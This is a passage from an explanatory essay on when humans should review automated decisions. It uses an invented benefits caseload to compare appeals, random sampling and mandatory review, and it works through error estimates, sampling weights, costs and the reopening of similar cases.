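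An organisation can avoid this by checking, after every successful appeal, which other decisions rest on the same reason. Suppose the bicycle marketplace reinstates 40 of its 200 wrongly suspended sellers on appeal, as before, and 60 of the 160 who never appealed had also photographed their goods on a grey mat. If the reviewer records the mat as the cause and the marketplace re-examines every suspension that depended on it, those 60 sellers also get their accounts back without having to appeal, bringing the total to 100.

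## The three triggers compared on one caseload

British disability appeals and US unemployment audits involve different decisions, reviewers and claimants, so comparing their results can't show which trigger for human review works best. An invented caseload can hold everything except the trigger constant. Suppose a benefits agency's software refuses 100,000 claims in a year, and 10,000 of those refusals are wrong. To begin with, assume that reviewers correct every mistake they look at and leave correct refusals alone.

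### The same 5,000 looks, spent two ways

Of the people refused, 5,000 appeal and 2,500 win. Appeals therefore correct 25% of the mistakes, and every second look leads to a correction.

The average covers claimants who appeal at very different rates. Suppose half of the mistakes affect people with an adviser, who appeal 40% of the time, and half affect people without one, who appeal 10% of the time.

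| | With an adviser | Without an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Corrected on appeal | 2,000 | 500 |
| Still wrong after appeals | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Corrected by a random sample of 5,000 instead | 250 | 250 |

If people without advisers appealed as often as people with them, appeals would correct 4,000 mistakes instead of 2,500. People with advisers win 80% of the successful appeals, so a manager who read only the appeal log might mistakenly conclude that the software wrongs them four times as often. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms that rely on appeal counts to report this unequal protection. The agency can count how many refused people in each group appealed, but not how many wronged people did.

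If the reviewers instead checked 5,000 refusals at random, they would find and correct about 500 mistakes, only 5% of all the mistakes. They would need to check 25,000 refusals to correct as many as the appeals do. But random checks would give everyone wrongly refused the same one-in-twenty chance of a correction. The agency could also estimate its error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points (with 95% confidence), which would put the number of wrong refusals between roughly 9,200 and 10,800.

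### Finding a fault that nobody reports

Suppose 100 of the wrongful refusals happen because the software counts a child's disability payment as the parent's income. The refusal letter gives only a total, so none of the parents notices the mistake or appeals.

Each of these refusals has a 5% chance of being in the random sample, so the sample includes five of the 100 on average. The chance that it includes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

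A reviewer who opens one of those files may still miss the mistake, because the income total is above the limit and the file doesn't show where the money came from. The chance that reviewers catch at least one such mistake falls to 92% if they recognise it half the time, and to 63% if they recognise it a fifth of the time.

Even a reviewer who corrects one of these refusals may take it for a typing error. Suppose a manager would suspect a fault only after seeing three mistakes with the same cause. If reviewers recognise half of these mistakes, the manager will see three only about 46% of the time. Three different people might also handle those cases, among about 250 unrelated corrections, so somebody has to record the cause of each mistake and count how often each cause occurs.

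### Reading every refusal

Under mandatory review, reviewers check 100,000 decisions, and perfect reviewers would correct all 10,000 mistakes. The table shows how many mistakes each design corrects with imperfect reviewers.

| Share of mistakes that reviewers recognise | On request, 5,000 looks | Random sample, 5,000 looks | Mandatory, 100,000 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
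| 50% | 1,250 | 250 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 2,000 |

In each row, mandatory review corrects four times as many mistakes as appeals do but takes twenty times as many reviews. Comparing within a row probably overstates the advantage of mandatory review, because appellants can point to the mistake and supply new evidence, while someone reading 100,000 files, nine in ten of them correct, has good reason to skim. If appeal reviewers recognised every mistake and mandatory reviewers recognised fewer than 25%, appeals would correct more mistakes with a twentieth as many reviews.

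Mandatory reviewers also have far more chances to do harm. If they reversed 5% of the 90,000 correct refusals, they would create 4,500 wrongful approvals.

In the random sample, weak reviewers make the estimated error rate too low. If they recognise only a fifth of the mistakes, the agency will estimate an error rate of 2%, plus or minus 0.4 points, when the true rate is 10%. The margin covers only sampling error, so it narrows as reviewers miss more mistakes and the estimate falls further below the true rate. Planting known errors in the sample would help the agency correct the estimate. If reviewers catch 20% of those, the agency can divide 2% by 0.2 to get 10%.

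### What a correction costs

If each review costs $30 and reviewers make no errors, appeals cost $60 per corrected mistake, while random sampling and mandatory review each cost $300. Those two cost the same per correction because mandatory review is a random sample that includes every file. Appeals would still be cheaper if reading one took less than five times as long as reading an ordinary file.

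The $60 does not include the claimants' own work. If each appellant spends four hours on the appeal, claimants spend eight hours for every mistake the agency corrects.

Real costs can be much higher. US law requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of the disability approvals made by state agencies before payment starts. In the 2024 financial year, it completed 358,000 reviews and sent 14,700 cases back to the states, according to its *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*. This led to about 5,700 changed decisions, or one for every 62 or so reviews. The total cost, including later appeals, was $74 million, or about $13,000 per changed decision. State staff make the original decisions, so these figures measure the cost of reviewing, not the accuracy of AI.

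The agency expects only about 3,200 of those people to remain refused after all appeals, which raises the cost to about $23,000 per lasting change. The other 2,500 or so will eventually get the benefit. Some may have new evidence or worse health by then, but in other cases the appeal probably corrected a reviewer's mistake.

The programme still saves about $12 for every $1 it costs, because a disability award can last for decades. An organisation therefore can't choose between designs on cost per correction alone. The savings ratio is also a poor guide to reviewing refusals, because correcting a wrongful refusal costs the government money. A programme that corrected thousands of them would appear to make a loss.

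### Appeals plus a small random sample

The invented agency can combine triggers. Suppose it keeps its appeals process and also checks 400 of the 95,000 refusals that nobody appealed. Of those 95,000 refusals, 7,500 (7.9%) are wrong, so reviewers should find about 32 mistakes among the 400. From that count, the agency can estimate that about 7,500 mistakes remain, plus or minus 2,500.

Adding the 2,500 mistakes the agency has already corrected gives a total of 7,500 to 12,500, so appeals are correcting between 20% and 33% of mistakes. The appeal record alone is consistent with any total from 2,500 to 97,500. With 8% more reviews, the agency has narrowed that range enough to estimate roughly what share of mistakes appeals correct. To halve the margin of error, it would need to check 1,600 refusals.

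A sample of 400 is much worse at finding particular faults. It has only about a 34% chance of including any of the 100 parents. To find faults of that size, an agency needs a sample in the thousands or a better idea of which cases to check.

The benefits agency can also use the sample to decide when to change the design. The ICO suggests that organisations switch to manual review when the accuracy of automated decisions falls below an agreed level, and agree in advance how long manual review will run while developers fix the system. If the agency had set a 5% limit on mistakes among unappealed refusals, this sample would trigger the switch, since even the low end of its estimate is 5.3%.

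The US Social Security Administration's Appeals Council has combined appeals with sampling for years. Claimants who lose a disability hearing can ask the council to review the decision. The administration's *Own Motion Review* (2016) explains that the council can also review decisions that nobody appealed. The council draws a random sample large enough to give valid results for each region, and a second sample of cases with features that make a mistake more likely. Both samples can include approvals as well as refusals. Judges make the original decisions, but the arrangement would work the same way for software.

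The council normally has 60 days to act. It can issue a new decision or send the case back, so it has more power than the unemployment auditors who confirmed mistakes that the law stopped them from correcting. The council generally leaves out some groups, such as people with terminal illnesses, and usually ignores mistakes that didn't affect the result.

### Checking some decisions more often than others

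Suppose 5,000 of the agency's unappealed refusals leave a family with no income. A simple random sample of 400 unappealed refusals would include about 21 of them, too few to learn much from. The agency could instead check 200 of the refusals that leave a family with no income and 200 of the rest.

| | Families with no income | Other refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Unappealed refusals | 5,000 | 90,000 |
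| Checked | 200 | 200 |
| Mistakes found | 48 | 14 |
| Refusals that each checked file represents | 25 | 450 |
| Estimated mistakes | 1,200 | 6,300 |

Multiplying each mistake by its weight, shown in the fourth row, gives the correct total of 7,500. An analyst who forgot the weights would see 62 mistakes in 400 files, or 15.5%, and estimate about 14,700 mistakes, nearly double the correct total. Checking more of the serious cases also makes the overall estimate less precise, with a margin of about 3,200 instead of 2,500. That loss of precision seems acceptable in exchange for learning that roughly a quarter of the most harmful refusals are wrong. The agency could oversample people without advisers in the same way.

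#### Sampling approvals

Wrongful approvals need their own sample, like the one that IRCC, Canada's immigration department, draws from its automatic visa approvals. Mistakes among approvals may be rarer and so harder to measure. If the benefits agency approved 400,000 claims and 1% were wrong, a sample of 400 would contain about four mistakes, and the estimated total could range from about 100 to 7,900. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes this weakness of plain random sampling. It proposes dividing cases into groups and, within each group, giving the cases most likely to be wrong a higher chance of selection.

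*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that Pinterest uses every day to measure how many views go to posts that break its rules. A post is more likely to enter the sample if many people saw it or if a moderation model gave it a high risk score. Pinterest then weights each post based on its chance of selection, so a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. For the same number of labels, sampling with the risk scores found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. The results correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is more evidence that flags give an incomplete picture.

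A language model labels most of the sample and people check a random part of it, so Pinterest's version involves less human review than the agency's. Pinterest also uses the labels only for measurement and doesn't remove posts because of them, so the system corrects nothing by itself.

False alarms become a serious problem when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable posts, about half of the violations it reports will be false. The benefits agency would have the same problem if 1% of its approvals were wrong and reviewers wrongly objected to 1% of the good ones. A second person should therefore confirm each apparent mistake before anyone multiplies it by a weight.

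#### Using scores to correct mistakes

Risk scores can also help reviewers correct more mistakes per review. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5% of decisions with the highest bias scores found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random 5%. The benefits agency could not match that with 5,000 reviews, because 55% of its 10,000 mistakes is 5,500. If its score found half that share, 5,000 reviews would find 2,750 mistakes, slightly more than appeals correct. But a score finds only the kind of mistake it was built for, so a bias score would do little for a man whose payslip the agency lost.

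*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence score with random checks to cover what the score misses. People review every decision in which the software's confidence falls below a threshold, and spot-check the rest at a fixed rate, say one in 50. At that rate, a mistake found in a spot check counts 50 times, because there are probably 49 more like it that nobody checked, so it raises the threshold sharply and sends more decisions to reviewers. A mistake found below the threshold lowers the threshold slightly.

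The organisation chooses what share of mistakes may go unreviewed, and over a long run the method keeps the actual share close to that target, unless mistakes are very rare. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the organisation then has to review more decisions. With random checks alone, it would have to review 75% of all decisions to let no more than 25% of mistakes go unreviewed.

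The guarantee holds only if reviewers are always right. If they recognised only half of the mistakes they reviewed, 62.5% of all mistakes would remain instead of 25%.

US states will soon have a strong financial reason to try such combinations for food assistance (SNAP). From October 2027, a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more is due to pay at least 5% of its benefit costs, which the federal government now covers in full. States already audit a random sample of cases to measure overpayments and underpayments, and many use risk models to choose which cases to check again.

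*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated adding a language model to risk scores to flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the typical state, getting the payment error rate below 6% with risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as using both. This result assumes that a five-minute check of a flag corrects a real error 80% of the time and that a ten-minute search of one part of a file succeeds half the time. How well AI would find these errors in practice is still unknown, and it can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. The simulation also doesn't show whether wrongful refusals would fall, so a state would still need to sample refusals separately.

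### Reopening similar cases

In each design so far, a review that finds an error corrects only that decision, unless the agency also reopens other cases affected by the same cause, as the bicycle marketplace could do for those involving grey mats.

Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden pictures, and its software then removed identical copies automatically. Users appealed 215 of the removals, and reviewers sided with them 210 times, according to the Oversight Board. The picture still stayed in the bank, and Meta reversed the remaining removals only after the board took up one user's case.

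A rule that had someone check the bank after three successful appeals about the same picture could have caught this much earlier, after the first three of those 210 users. The board recommended that Meta reassess banked pictures when many people appeal and many of them win, and Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* lists this as "implementing in part".

When the board rules on a post, Meta applies the ruling to identical posts in a similar context where that is technically and operationally possible, according to Meta's *oversight board cases*. Context matters because one person may share a picture to praise violence and another to condemn it. The company acknowledges that its systems can't find every near-copy.

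The benefits agency would face the same difficulty with the 100 parents. Suppose a reviewer finds one of them in the random sample and traces the mistake to the child's payment. If the agency's records show that 400 refusals involved such a payment, reviewers can reopen all 400 and correct the 100 that were wrong. That takes four reviews per correction, compared with ten for random checks. If the records show only "income too high", the agency may have to search tens of thousands of files to find the other 99.
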